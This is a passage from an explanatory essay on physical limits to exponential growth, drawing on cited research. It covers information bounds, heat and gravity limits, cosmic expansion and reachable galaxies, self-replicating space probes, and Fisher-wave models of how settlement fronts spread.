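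The proven version of the Bekenstein bound is narrower than the popular one. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call the idea that it limits all information "folklore rather than established fact". They studied messages sent to an accelerating receiver and found that ordinary bits and quantum bits obey the bound. Zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource useful for tasks such as identifying quantum states, can exceed it. The bound also holds for zero-bits if it restricts the energy and space of both sender and receiver. That seems to be the relevant case for a population that must write and read its memories inside the region it occupies.

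Lloyd's speed limit has been challenged as both too low and too high. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes quantum systems that carry out a long calculation in about the time that the theorem requires for flipping one bit. These systems pass through only a few fully distinguishable states, however many steps the calculation has. Energy alone therefore does not limit computing speed, and Jordan concludes that a speed limit also needs something like a limit on how densely information can be packed or how fast it can travel. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* finds Lloyd's limit too high by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing.

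Errors of this size don't change the conclusion about growth. If the true ceiling on information were a billion times higher, growth at 1% a year could continue for only about 2,100 years longer. The conclusion holds as long as there is some ceiling on how much information a finite region with finite energy can hold. Sandberg and Manheim give a further reason to expect one. A device with unlimited memory could sort fast molecules from slow ones for ever without having to erase its records, which would make it a perpetual motion machine.

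### Heat and gravity

Packed entities usually reach other limits before they run out of volume. In 1964 the British physicist John Fremlin calculated how many people the Earth could hold if they solved every food supply problem. His figures, as reported by TIME, start with 3 billion people, doubling every 37 years. By clearing wildlife, giving up meat and replacing sea life with plankton, they could feed 3,000 billion by 2334. Warming the poles with orbiting mirrors could support five times as many. Synthetic food, made partly from human corpses, would raise the total to a million billion, or two people per square metre.

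Fremlin's final limit was 60 million billion people, or 120 per square metre of the Earth's surface, living in air-conditioned buildings 2,000 storeys high. Each person would still have about 17 square metres of floor. But their bodies and machines would produce so much heat that the planet's outer surface would glow orange-red. The population would reach this limit after about 24 doublings, or just under 900 years. A later study, *Environmental thermodynamic limitations on global human population*, puts the maximum at 1.3 million billion if people are to live at 27°C, and at up to 4 million billion with solar-powered heat pumps. On Fremlin's schedule, the population would reach the lower of these figures about 200 years before it reached his limit.

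Heat is a problem for any large crowd because every member produces it but only the surface can shed it. Reilly and Lloyd put a human body's output at about 100 watts. If each of the 8 billion people in the packed-ball example gave off that much, the surface of their kilometre-wide ball would have to be at about 1,170°C to shed the heat, so the ball would fail before it grew at all.

Spreading out helps, but the heat must still leave through the outer boundary. With a boundary at 27°C, the largest possible population grows as the square of time, and growth at 1% a year would reach that limit after about 7,300 years. Switching from bodies to computers as efficient as the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, would add only about 160 years.

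Gravity also imposes a limit. Doubling the mass of a black hole doubles its radius, while doubling the mass of a ball of water increases its radius by only 26%. A large enough ball of water would therefore fit inside a black hole of the same mass. This happens when the ball's radius is about 2.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun and its mass is that of 136 million Suns. People have about the density of water. At 70 kilograms each, today's population growing at 1% a year would reach that mass after about 6,100 years.

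The population could avoid this by spreading out more thinly as it grew. In static space, the mass inside a ball of radius R must stay below Rc²/2G, so the maximum mass rises in proportion to R and the maximum average density falls as 1/R². The number of entities of a given mass can therefore grow only in proportion to time t. Malthus assumed the same linear growth for food, but here the limit comes from gravity. The table compares the limits for human bodies, starting from 8 billion people and growing at 1% a year.

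| Limit | Largest population grows as | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | t³ | 12,000 years |
| Gravity, with falling density | t | 8,100 years |
| Heat, with the boundary at 27°C | t² | 7,300 years |
| Gravity, at the density of water | does not grow | 6,100 years |

The straight-line limit applies only to static space. Reilly and Lloyd note that the universe as a whole is about as dense as a black hole of the same size, yet it is expanding.

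When gravity sets the limit, an entity's mass matters more than its volume. The diamond minds would reach the straight-line limit after about 11,000 years, but minds in the smallest possible regions would reach it after 8,700 years because they are so much heavier. The Bekenstein bound makes this trade-off between size and mass unavoidable at the extreme, because halving the radius of a region that holds a fixed amount of information doubles its least possible mass.

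### Shared, slowed and stored minds

Each mind needs some storage of its own, even when several run on one computer. Minds can share a processor by taking turns, and they can share a single copy of any knowledge they have in common, but each also has its own memories and current state. If every mind has at least d bits that it cannot share, then N minds need at least Nd bits, so the footprint of each mind is at least the space needed to store d bits.

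Only perfect duplicates can avoid needing space of their own. If two minds are in exactly the same state and use the same memory and processor, there is physically one process, which someone could count as two minds or as a trillion. The count could then grow at any rate without anything in the world changing. But if each duplicate must have its own hardware, each one takes up space.

A program a few lines long could step through every pattern of 10¹⁵ bits and, given enough time, produce every mind that fits in that much memory. Sandberg and Manheim observe that each added bit doubles the number of states a memory can represent. The number of possible minds therefore grows exponentially even if memory grows only linearly, but the memory is in only one of those states at a time.

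Slowing minds down saves energy and reduces heat, but a slow mind needs as much memory as a fast one. Continual slowing would also limit how much each mind could ever experience. Suppose memory were unlimited and a fixed amount of computing power served a population growing at 1% a year. Each mind's share of that power, and so its speed, would shrink by 1% a year. Over the whole of the future, a mind that began at full speed would experience only 100 years (1/r, where r is the growth rate). A mind created a thousand years later would experience less than two days. If the computing power grew as the cube of time, these totals would be larger but still finite.

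In 1979, Freeman Dyson proposed a different use of slowness. He argued that in a universe that kept cooling, life could hibernate for longer and longer periods and fit an endless series of thoughts into a finite supply of energy. Krauss and Starkman objected in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that a conscious being has to observe things and, with a finite memory, erase old memories, and that both give off heat. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson answered that his argument still worked for analog computers, though not for digital ones. It fails for both if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, because the temperature then cannot fall below a fixed minimum. Even if Dyson were right, hibernation would give a limited population more time to think, but it would not make room for more members.

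Stored minds that nobody runs need memory but almost no power, except to repair errors in that memory. At one atom per bit, they are the diamond crystals in the third row, which reach the gravity limit after 11,000 years and the volume limit after 15,100. Whether a mind that is not running counts as an entity is a matter of definition. If it does, each stored mind is an entity that takes up space. If only running minds count, an archive can grow without adding to the population, and each running mind needs energy as well as memory.

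## How much space can be reached, and how fast

A population can use only the space and matter it can reach, however little room its members need. In the proof, only the speed of light limited the population's spread, so the contents of the reachable region grew as t³. Less is reachable in the real universe, because matter is clumped with wide gaps in between, and the expansion of space carries most galaxies away too fast for anyone to reach them.

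### A flat galaxy with wide gaps around it

If settlers spread out from the Earth at light speed, the number of stars within their reach would grow as the cube of the elapsed time for only about 500 years. The Milky Way is a disc some 100,000 light years across, but most of its stars lie in a layer about 1,000 light years thick, and the Sun is near the middle of that layer. The settlers would at first find new stars in every direction. After 500 years they would reach the top and bottom of the layer, and the number of stars within reach would then grow roughly as the square of the elapsed time, because new stars would lie mainly around the rim of a widening disc.

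*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) uses a density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light year in an example set near a star like the Sun. At that density, a ball with a radius of 10,000 light years would hold about 17 billion stars, but the part of the layer inside it holds only 1.3 billion. Exponential growth makes up this factor of 13 quickly. Suppose again that a population of 8 billion people, each weighing 70 kilograms, grows by 1% a year and can turn whole stars into people. They would use up every star within reach after about 6,500 years if stars filled the ball evenly, and after about 6,300 years in the flat layer.

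Slower growth would run into the edge of the galaxy's disc. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, points out that using up the galaxy's material would take at least 100,000 years, the time light takes to cross it. Using up the material of the Virgo cluster, some 60 million light years away, would take at least 60 million years. Andromeda, the next large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years from the Milky Way, with only a few small galaxies in between. While the settlement front crossed that gap, t³ would grow by a factor of about 36,000, but the number of stars within reach would hardly change.

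The gaps even out only on a very large scale. The philosopher Ord (2021) writes in *The Edges of Our Universe* that cosmologists treat matter as evenly spread above about 300 million light years, though some empty regions are larger. A ball of that radius holds roughly 100,000 galaxies. Beyond that distance, the front can fairly be described as a smooth sphere. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2017) compared such a sphere with a branching spread from galaxy to galaxy across a map of more than 40,000 galaxies, and the two matched closely. Growth therefore becomes cubic again for a few billion years, until the expansion of the universe slows it.

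### Expanding space and the event horizon

Distant galaxies are moving away from ours, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Space is stretching like a rubber band with marks on it. Every mark moves away from every other, and the marks furthest apart separate fastest. Atoms, planets and galaxies do not stretch, because electrical forces or gravity hold them together. Gravity also holds the Milky Way in a group of 55 galaxies, the Local Group. Space stretches between such groups.

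Galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light years away recede from us faster than light. Davis (2025) explains in *The Expanding Universe* that this does not violate relativity, because a recession speed is not a velocity in any one observer's frame of reference. Nothing overtakes a beam of light travelling through space, but the space ahead of the beam grows while the beam crosses it.

Cosmologists keep track of this with a scale factor, a(t), which is 1 today and 2 when the distances between groups of galaxies have doubled. They also use comoving distance, which works like a map that shows the galaxies where they are today. When the scale factor is 2, a beam that crosses one light year of space advances only half a light year on the map. The map distance that light leaving now will have covered by time t is therefore

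R(t) = ∫ c dt′ / a(t′), taken from now to t

In static space a is always 1, so R = ct and the reach has no limit. If space expands exponentially at a rate H, then a = e^(Ht) and

R(t) = (c/H)(1 − e^(−Ht))

However long the light travels, it never gets further than c/H on the map. It keeps moving forever but passes galaxies less and less often.

The expansion of the universe seems likely to become exponential. It slowed for about the first 7.5 billion years after the Big Bang and has been speeding up since, from an unknown cause that cosmologists call dark energy. The standard model of cosmology treats dark energy as a cosmological constant, with the same density at all times. In that case, the expansion will become exponential, with c/H equal to 17.3 billion light years. The universe has not yet reached that state, and the present limit is slightly smaller. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light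 years, and a newer calculation in *Cosmological horizons* (2025) gives 16.59 ± 0.18 billion.

This limit is the cosmic event horizon. Davis calculates that light from the galaxies now crossing it reaches us stretched to about 2.8 times its original wavelength. Telescopes still detect light that these galaxies emitted billions of years ago, but nothing that leaves the Earth today will ever reach them.

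Ord calls everything inside the horizon the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Travellers at light speed could reach half of these galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. Doubling the travel time from 30 to 60 billion years thus multiplies the number of galaxies within reach by 1.8, whereas in static space it would multiply the number by eight.

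The maximum population therefore eventually becomes constant, so growth must stop altogether rather than just slow down, as it would in static space.

For most growth rates, the horizon is too far away to be the limit. By Ord's figures, all the matter inside it has a mass of about 3 × 10⁵² kilograms, including dark matter, which nobody knows how to use. If today's population grew by 1% a year, it would need all of this matter after about 9,400 years, only 3,100 years after using up the stars within reach. By then, nobody could have travelled even a tenth of the way across the Milky Way. The horizon could become the limit only if growth were slower than about a millionth of a percent a year, or one doubling every 70 million years.

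There is also no hurry to set out. About three galaxies a year pass beyond the horizon, which is one part in five billion of the affectable universe. Ord calculates that waiting a million years would put 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years would put 20% out of reach. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be within reach.

### If dark energy changes

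All these figures assume that dark energy stays constant, which is now in doubt. In March 2025 the DESI survey combined its map of nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars with other measurements and found signs that dark energy may be weakening. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports further evidence, from exploding stars, that it is changing. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) adds that the final results of another galaxy survey, 20 years in the making, do not quite fit the standard model. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and end in a "Big Crunch".

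Whether dark energy changes over time is not settled. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) notes that the DESI signal depends on combining several datasets, and that a 2026 result moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. The expansion is also still accelerating, according to Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026).

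Ord sorts the possibilities by a number, w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density:

- A cosmological constant has w = −1. If w lies between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and the reachable matter is still finite.
- If w is above −1/3, the horizon disappears, and a beam of light would in time pass any galaxy one cares to name.
- If w is below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, in a "Big Rip".

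Exponential growth would have to end even without a cosmic horizon. As long as space expands, a traveller covers less than ct, measured in today's distances, so the amount of matter within reach grows more slowly than t³. If dark energy faded away completely, leaving only matter to govern the expansion, the number of galaxies within reach would in the long run grow in proportion to t. A Big Crunch or a Big Rip would end all growth at a definite date.

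### More space but no more matter

The expansion of space is a valid objection to the whole argument if growth is measured by volume. If lengths in the far future double every 12 billion years, as Ord calculates, volume doubles every 4 billion years. The settled region would expand along with space, so its volume in cubic light years would grow exponentially and eventually exceed any fixed multiple of t³.

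The expansion of the universe adds volume, but the new volume is almost empty. In 40 billion years, the volume would double ten times, spreading the same galaxies through about a thousand times as much space. An entity needs matter and energy as well as room, and expansion supplies neither. It also doesn't add room where people would live, because the Local Group stays the same size.

Dark energy is a possible exception. If it is a cosmological constant, its density does not fall as space expands, so the total amount grows with the volume. Ord remarks that if anyone could extract usable energy from it, the supply would far exceed all other sources. Nobody knows how to do this. An engine needs a difference to run on, and a cosmological constant has the same density everywhere. Dark energy is also so thin that a cube of space containing one person's mass of it would be more than two million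 kilometres wide.

Even if people could live on dark energy, exponential growth could continue only as fast as space grows, about 0.00000002% a year. The population would also split into groups that could never meet again, because in that distant future nothing more than 17.3 billion light years away could ever return.

### The price of speed

The cubic limit holds even if nobody travels near the speed of light, but how close a population might come to it depends on whether such travel is possible. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send a self-copying machine to every reachable galaxy. They wanted to show how easily an older civilisation elsewhere could have reached the Milky Way by now.

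Their plan begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and build more solar collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam back energy for more mining. Each cycle takes five years, and the power grows exponentially. The machines do most of the digging in the last four of the plan's 31 years, and the exponential growth ends when they have used up the planet.

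The collectors then power electromagnetic guns, which launch the probes. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. The rocket largely determines the probe's mass because it has to carry its fuel all the way. A fission rocket that could stop 30 grams from 99% of the speed of light would need to be heavier than Jupiter, so the faster probes use better engines.

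| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Reach in light years | Galaxies within reach | Energy for all launches | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ joules | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ joules | 2.3 hours |

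The last column assumes that the collectors surround the Sun and that a sixth of its output ends up in the probes. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, and partly because their probes get a single push and the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. In *Space races*, Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light could go almost twice as far if it stopped every billion years to build a new launcher.

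The weakest assumption is the 30-gram replicator, because no one has built a machine of any size that can land on an asteroid and copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore repeated the calculation with a 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980. Collecting the energy then takes about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the journey.

Collisions with dust are a greater danger to a probe than the distance it must travel. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive anything smaller, and calculate that about 31 probes must be launched for one to reach the most distant galaxies. They allow 40 probes per galaxy at 99% of light speed and two per galaxy at the lower speeds.

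Sandberg's later report derives more general limits. Suppose a civilisation turns a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, with no losses. The probes' speed is then

v = c√(1 − f²)

Using half the mass as fuel gives 87% of light speed, and using nine-tenths gives 99.5%. If the probes could keep up these speeds, using nine-tenths would put about 1.5 times as much of the universe within reach, but there would be only a fifth as many probes of the same mass.

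Heavier probes can survive larger grains. At 87% of light speed, a probe as strong as diamond would need a mass of at least 3.4 kilograms to withstand a grain of 2.5 micrograms, which Sandberg considers a plausible hazard. Thin gas also heats the probe, because at these speeds it strikes like a beam of radiation. A cube one metre wide would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed. A long, narrow probe could go faster. None of these limits prevents a front from moving at a large fraction of light speed.

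Sandberg also asked what would happen if two groups from the same species raced to claim the universe. If each knows the other's plans, the group with more resources can take everything. It sends probes of the same mass to the same places as the weaker group and uses its extra energy to make them faster. If the weaker group concentrates on a few targets, the stronger group can do the same. This result assumes that nobody can seize territory once someone else has claimed it, because the owners could destroy its resources first. It fails if the weaker group launches in secret, or if both sides have reached the highest speed their probes can survive.

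A group that settles nearby systems first can reach a distant target sooner than a faster group that heads straight there. In Sandberg's example, one group travels directly to a target 200 light years away at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. A group with fewer resources, limited to 55%, would need 361 years to make the same trip. If it first spreads through neighbouring systems and gathers their resources, it can launch faster probes and arrive after 214 years. The cubic ceiling applies to both groups together, so whatever one claims lowers the ceiling for the other.

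### Settlements that can never call home

A civilisation that spread this far would lose touch with most of itself. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance to the event horizon, about 16.6 billion light years, as a budget. Everything that takes time uses up some of it, at the rate at which light could have travelled. If settlers move at a fraction v of light speed, a journey over a map distance R uses R/v of the budget, and a signal back home uses another R. The furthest settlement that can still report its arrival is therefore at the distance R₁ where

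R₁/v + R₁ = 16.6 billion light years

Settlers who travelled at a fraction v of light speed and never stopped would eventually get as far as v times 16.6 billion light years. They can send word home from a fraction 1/(1 + v)³ of the final territory's volume. This fraction is half at 26% of light speed, 30% at 50%, and about an eighth close to light speed. Olson writes that, for the people at home, settling the rest is much like settling the inside of a black hole.

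Expanding more slowly would shrink the territory that could still send messages home. At 26% of light speed, that territory would be about a fourteenth as large as at nearly light speed. A larger share of the final territory would be close to home, but only because the total would be so much smaller.

Even places within reach of each other can exchange only a limited number of messages. Olson calculates that the Milky Way and the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, six million light years away, could exchange about 2,770 messages before cosmic expansion separated them permanently. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, the number is about 70. The final ceiling in the spatial argument includes every entity, whether or not it can still report back. If the civilisation includes only entities that can, the ceiling is at most an eighth as high.

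### Physics that would break the premise

Even if travel faster than light were possible, a higher fixed speed limit would only delay the end of exponential growth, just as in static space. The matter within reach would still be finite. Only speeds that increased without bound would remove the limit on growth.

No experiment has found anything that outruns light, and relativity gives strong reason to doubt that anything could. Observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two distant events came first if light could not have passed between them. According to some observers, a signal faster than light would therefore arrive before it left, and two such signals could carry a message into the sender's own past. Sandberg excludes faster-than-light travel from his model because settling the universe "as early as possible" would then have no clear meaning. The number of entities that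 exist at time t would have no clear meaning either. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a bubble of distorted space that general relativity would allow to move faster than light, but it requires large amounts of negative energy, which nobody knows how to produce.

Wormholes have the same problem, since they would need negative energy to stay open. A wormhole has two mouths joined by a short tunnel, and someone would also have to carry one mouth to its destination by ordinary flight. Wormholes therefore cannot make any galaxy beyond the event horizon reachable.

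Wormholes could shorten the wait, though. Clocks on a fast ship run slow by the factor γ, and a wormhole's two mouths would stay synchronised through the tunnel. If a ship carried one mouth away at a γ of 1,000, people at home could step through a year later and come out about 1,000 light years away. At a γ of 100 million, where Sandberg expects collisions with the background radiation to start creating particles, the mouths could pass 99% of the reachable galaxies in about a thousand years by the clocks at home. Growth at 1% a year could then continue for the 9,400 years calculated above, until it had used all the matter inside the horizon. That is 3,100 years longer than without wormholes.

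New universes would make the premise false. Krauss and Starkman, who were otherwise pessimistic about life in an accelerating universe, allowed that strong gravity might change the shape of space enough for life or information to cross what look like absolute barriers. They mentioned "baby universes" in which conscious life might eventually appear. If people could make and move into such universes, and if every new universe could produce more, the number of places to live would grow exponentially. The population would then be like the replicators on the branching tree, which never run out of vacant cells. Krauss and Starkman offered the idea as a hope rather than a prediction, and nobody has observed another universe or knows how to make or enter one.

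## How crowding turns exponential growth into growth at the edge

Most populations would stop growing exponentially long before the speed of light could stop them, because their members run out of free space nearby. Suppose each member is a cube that can reproduce only into an empty neighbouring site. In a solid block of 1,000 cubes, ten along each side, only the 49% on the surface can reproduce. That share falls to 6% in a block of a million cubes and 0.6% in a block of a billion.

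Suppose that only the members within a distance w of the edge have room to multiply, and that they multiply at a rate r. The volume of this outer layer is roughly its surface area times w. Each year the layer adds r times its own volume, so the edge moves outwards at a constant speed v = rw. The radius therefore grows in proportion to time, and the population grows as t² on a flat surface and as t³ in open space. A fixed speed limit produces the same powers of time, but here the speed can be far below that of light.

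A population small enough to fit inside the layer still grows exponentially. On a flat surface, if the area of a disc of radius R grows at the rate r, its edge moves at speed rR/2. Exponential growth has to end when the edge reaches its top speed v, at a radius of 2v/r. In open space the radius is 3v/r, and the light cage is the case in which v is the speed of light.

Biologists use the flat version of this formula for cells in a dish. *Collective rotational motion of freely-expanding T84 epithelial cell colonies* (2022) reports that in growing clusters of cells from a human gut line, the average area per cell stayed constant after an initial phase, so new cells had as much room as earlier ones. All the clusters were below the critical size. In a larger cluster, the cells at the edge cannot move outwards fast enough to make room, so the density rises and cells begin to stop dividing.

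### Tiling a surface

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* applies the same reasoning to factories that copy themselves on the Moon, using an analysis by Taneja and Walsh. The factories are identical, get all their materials from the ground and never move. Each builds one copy per cycle against one of its free sides. Of the regular polygons, only triangles, squares and hexagons can cover a surface with identical copies.

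A triangular factory has used up its three sides after three cycles, so a population of triangles stops doubling after the third generation. Squares stop doubling after the fourth generation and hexagons after the fifth, because other factories block a hexagon's sixth side before it can build there. From then on, only factories at the border can keep building, and the total grows quadratically. For one arrangement of squares, the number of factories after n cycles is 2n² − 6n + 8.

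| Cycles | Doubling every cycle | Square factories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 6 | 64 | 44 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 148 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 688 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 1,628 |

The formula matches doubling exactly up to the fourth cycle. After that, each cycle adds only four more factories than the one before.

Scattering the first factories widely postpones the slowdown. After nine cycles the squares in the table form a single block of 116, and 20 cycles later there are 1,516. If 116 factories instead started about 40 widths apart, each could double four times and then spread in every direction, making almost 80,000 in total after 20 cycles. By then the patches would be close to merging, and soon only the outer rim of the whole group could grow. To keep growing exponentially, the population would have to found new patches in exponentially rising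 numbers and at ever greater distances.

Factories that can move, or can send their copies elsewhere, could keep growing exponentially for a long time on a planet. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study, estimated that machines that copy themselves in a year would need to move no faster than a few metres an hour. That seems too low, because by the time such a population covered half the Moon, its border would have to advance 100 to 200 metres an hour. This is still slower than walking pace, so exponential growth could continue until the surface was nearly full.

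### Probes that copy themselves every 500 years

Between the stars, travel takes much longer. The NASA study compared two formulas for a fleet of self-copying probes that starts with one. If copying is the bottleneck, the number of probes after T years is

N = e^(T/τ)

where τ is the copying time. If travel is the bottleneck, the number follows the cubic formula from the proof, with the speed V of the fleet's outer boundary in place of c and one probe for each useful star system. The fleet can never exceed the lower of the two numbers.

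In the case that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* later repeated, the copying time τ is 500 years and V is 10% of the speed of light. The copying time goes back to the design in Robert Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*. The first formula treats copying as continuous, so the fleet grows 2.7-fold every 500 years, or 0.2% a year. If one star system in ten is useful, as the NASA study assumed, and there are 0.004 systems per cubic light year, as in Sandberg's example, the two curves cross after about 6,500 years, with about 460,000 probes within 650 light years.

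The change from exponential to cubic growth would probably come sooner. If the probes always fill the nearest free systems first, their border must move at 10% of light speed once its radius reaches 3Vτ, or 150 light years. It reaches that radius after about 4,300 years, when there are about 5,700 probes. To keep growing exponentially until year 6,500, the fleet would have to send some probes far ahead in the early centuries, leaving gaps for later generations to fill.

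The cubic phase would also be short, because probes at this speed would reach the top and bottom of the galaxy's layer of stars after about 5,000 years. Growth would then become roughly quadratic.

Other assumptions change the date less than one might expect. In *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, Freitas and Francisco Valdes gave the time between generations as about 1,000 years. With that figure, the curves cross after almost 15,000 years. If the probes kept the 500-year copying time but travelled at nearly the speed of light, the curves would cross after about 9,200 years. If probes could copy themselves in one year, their number would never grow exponentially, because the next useful star would usually be more than a year's flight away, even at light speed.

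### The Fisher wave

These formulas assume a speed for the border. In 1937 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed how to calculate it from the way individuals multiply and move. He was studying how an advantageous gene spreads through a population. The mathematicians Kolmogorov, Petrovsky and Piskunov studied the same equation in the same year:

∂N/∂t = rN(1 − N/K) + D ∂²N/∂x²

Here N is the population density at position x. The first term on the right is logistic growth up to the carrying capacity K. The second describes random movement, with the diffusion coefficient D measuring how quickly individuals wander. On a flat surface, D is the average squared distance they move divided by four times the elapsed time.

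Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, derive the speed of the front as follows:

1. Far ahead of the front, few individuals have arrived, so N/K is close to zero and crowding does not matter.
2. Suppose that the density there falls off with distance as e^(−bx), and that the whole pattern moves forward at speed v without changing shape. The equation then requires vb = r + Db², or v = r/b + Db.
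3. This speed is large if b is very small or very large. It is lowest when b = √(r/D), where it equals 2√(rD).

Kolmogorov and his colleagues proved that a population that starts with a sharp edge settles into spreading at this lowest speed. Its radius then grows linearly, like that of the factories on the Moon.

Suppose that people settle on average 10 kilometres from their birthplace, in a random direction, and that a generation lasts 25 years. Then D is about one square kilometre a year. If the population grows by 1% a year where there is room, the front advances by 200 metres a year. The whole population can keep growing by 1% a year only until its radius reaches 2v/r, which is 40 kilometres. At a radius of 400 kilometres, it grows by 0.1% a year, although people at the front still have as many children as before.

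The front's speed is proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so doubling the growth rate makes the front only 41% faster. Geography affects the speed through the diffusion coefficient, D. Newman and Sagan reply to critics who said that diffusion would have brought European settlers to Minnesota long before California. They write that the critics had forgotten that D is high for people who travel by sea and low for those who cross land.

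### A slow front among the stars

Newman, an applied mathematician, and Sagan, an astronomer, wanted to know how fast settlers would spread through the galaxy. They argued that earlier writers had confused the speed of a spaceship with the speed of the settlement front, which is slower because new colonies need time before they can send out colonies of their own. They called American space exploration a fifth-order Phoenician venture. The Phoenicians settled Carthage, the Carthaginians settled ports in Spain, the Spanish reached America, and each step took centuries or more.

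When Fisher's equation is changed so that people emigrate more readily from crowded places, the front has a sharp edge instead of a thin tail reaching far ahead, and it moves more slowly. The speed falls from 2√(rD) to about 0.7√(rD) when D rises in proportion to density, and to about 0.45√(rD) when D rises with the square of density.

Their estimate assumed that each colony's population would grow by 0.01% a year, that habitable systems would be about 10 light years apart, and that one person in a hundred million would emigrate each year. That emigration rate is roughly equivalent to launching a ship with 10,000 people from the Earth every century. The front would advance by about four light years every million years, more slowly than the Voyager spacecraft. Settlers from the nearest civilisation would take more than 30 million years to reach the Earth, or 13 billion years if populations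 didn't grow.

Eric Jones (not the Jones who wrote about limiters and growthers) had reached a very different result in 1976. In his simulations, the front moved at least about a tenth as fast as the ships. Newman and Sagan traced the difference to the worlds in the interior. In Jones's model, every full world sends out settlers, so the number of settlers is proportional to the population N, and N grows exponentially. In theirs, only worlds near the border send out settlers, so the number of settlers is proportional to the surface area of the settled region, or N^(2/3). Then dN/dt = aN^(2/3), and a population that starts near zero grows as the cube of time, N = (at/3)³.

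They gave two reasons why the interior worlds would stop launching ships. These worlds would need all their resources to support their own people, and their ships would have further to go. The second reason seems stronger. Even if the interior worlds kept launching ships, the front could not move faster than the ships, so growth in Jones's model would also eventually become cubic. With ships travelling at 10% of light speed, the two estimates of the front's speed differ by a factor of about 2,500.

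The low growth rate is the most doubtful of Newman and Sagan's assumptions. They defended it with the spatial argument itself. Citing von Hoerner, they noted that growth of 2% a year would fill every habitable planet within 160 light years in 500 years, even if settlers travelled at light speed. Since "exponentials defeat power laws" on every planet, they concluded that any civilisation capable of star travel must have learned to keep its growth close to zero. But the argument only shows that the average growth rate must fall. Settlers on an empty planet could still multiply as fast as the American colonists did, while populations on the crowded worlds behind them stayed constant. If the frontier population grew by 1% a year, the front would move ten times faster.

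The emigration rate is also a guess. By Newman and Sagan's figures, Europeans emigrated to North America in the eighteenth century at about 30,000 times the rate the two assumed for interstellar emigration. They called their result's dependence on such choices "entrancingly weak", but with a higher emigration rate and longer journeys, the result falls from 30 million years to about 100,000.

Machines would avoid most of these delays, because a probe does not have to fill a planet with people before it builds the next ship. According to *Self replicating probes in SETI* (2022), such probes were crucial to Frank Tipler's case against Sagan in the early 1980s. At the density of useful stars assumed above, neighbours are about 14 light years apart. A fleet that reached the next star every 500 years would advance at nearly 3% of light speed, about 7,000 times faster than Newman and Sagan's front.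 Sagan's distinction still holds, because the probes fly at 10% of light speed and the front moves at less than a third of that.

### When a few individuals jump far ahead

Fisher's equation assumes that individuals move short distances, but seeds sometimes blow across a sea and an infected traveller can board an aeroplane. A single distant arrival can found a new colony, which grows on all sides and sends out long-distance migrants of its own. These colonies give the population more edge from which to grow.

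In *The acceleration of evolutionary spread by long-range dispersal* (2014), Hallatschek and the physicist Daniel Fisher worked out how much difference such jumps make, which depends on how quickly jumps become rarer with distance. In their model, the chance of jumping further than a distance x is proportional to 1/x^μ, so doubling the distance makes such jumps 2^μ times rarer. The table gives the results in terms of this factor.

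| Factor on a flat surface | Factor in open space | How the radius grows |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8 | More than 16 | In proportion to time |
| Between 4 and 8 | Between 8 and 16 | As a higher power of time |
| Between 1 and 4 | Between 1 and 8 | Faster than any power of time, but slower than exponentially |
| Almost 1 | Almost 1 | Almost exponentially |

They reached these results by asking how a place at the edge of the settled region at time T became occupied. In the fast-growing cases, this typically happens through a single long jump at about time T/2. The jump starts somewhere in the settled region, which then has radius R(T/2). The new outpost has about T/2 left to grow and reach the place, so the jump must land within about R(T/2) of it.

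On a flat surface, the number of such jumps is proportional to the time available, the area of the source and the area of the target, multiplied by the chance of a jump between two given points. That chance falls as 1/R(T)^(2+μ). The edge lies where the expected number of jumps is about one:

T · R(T/2)² · R(T/2)² / R(T)^(2+μ) ≈ constant

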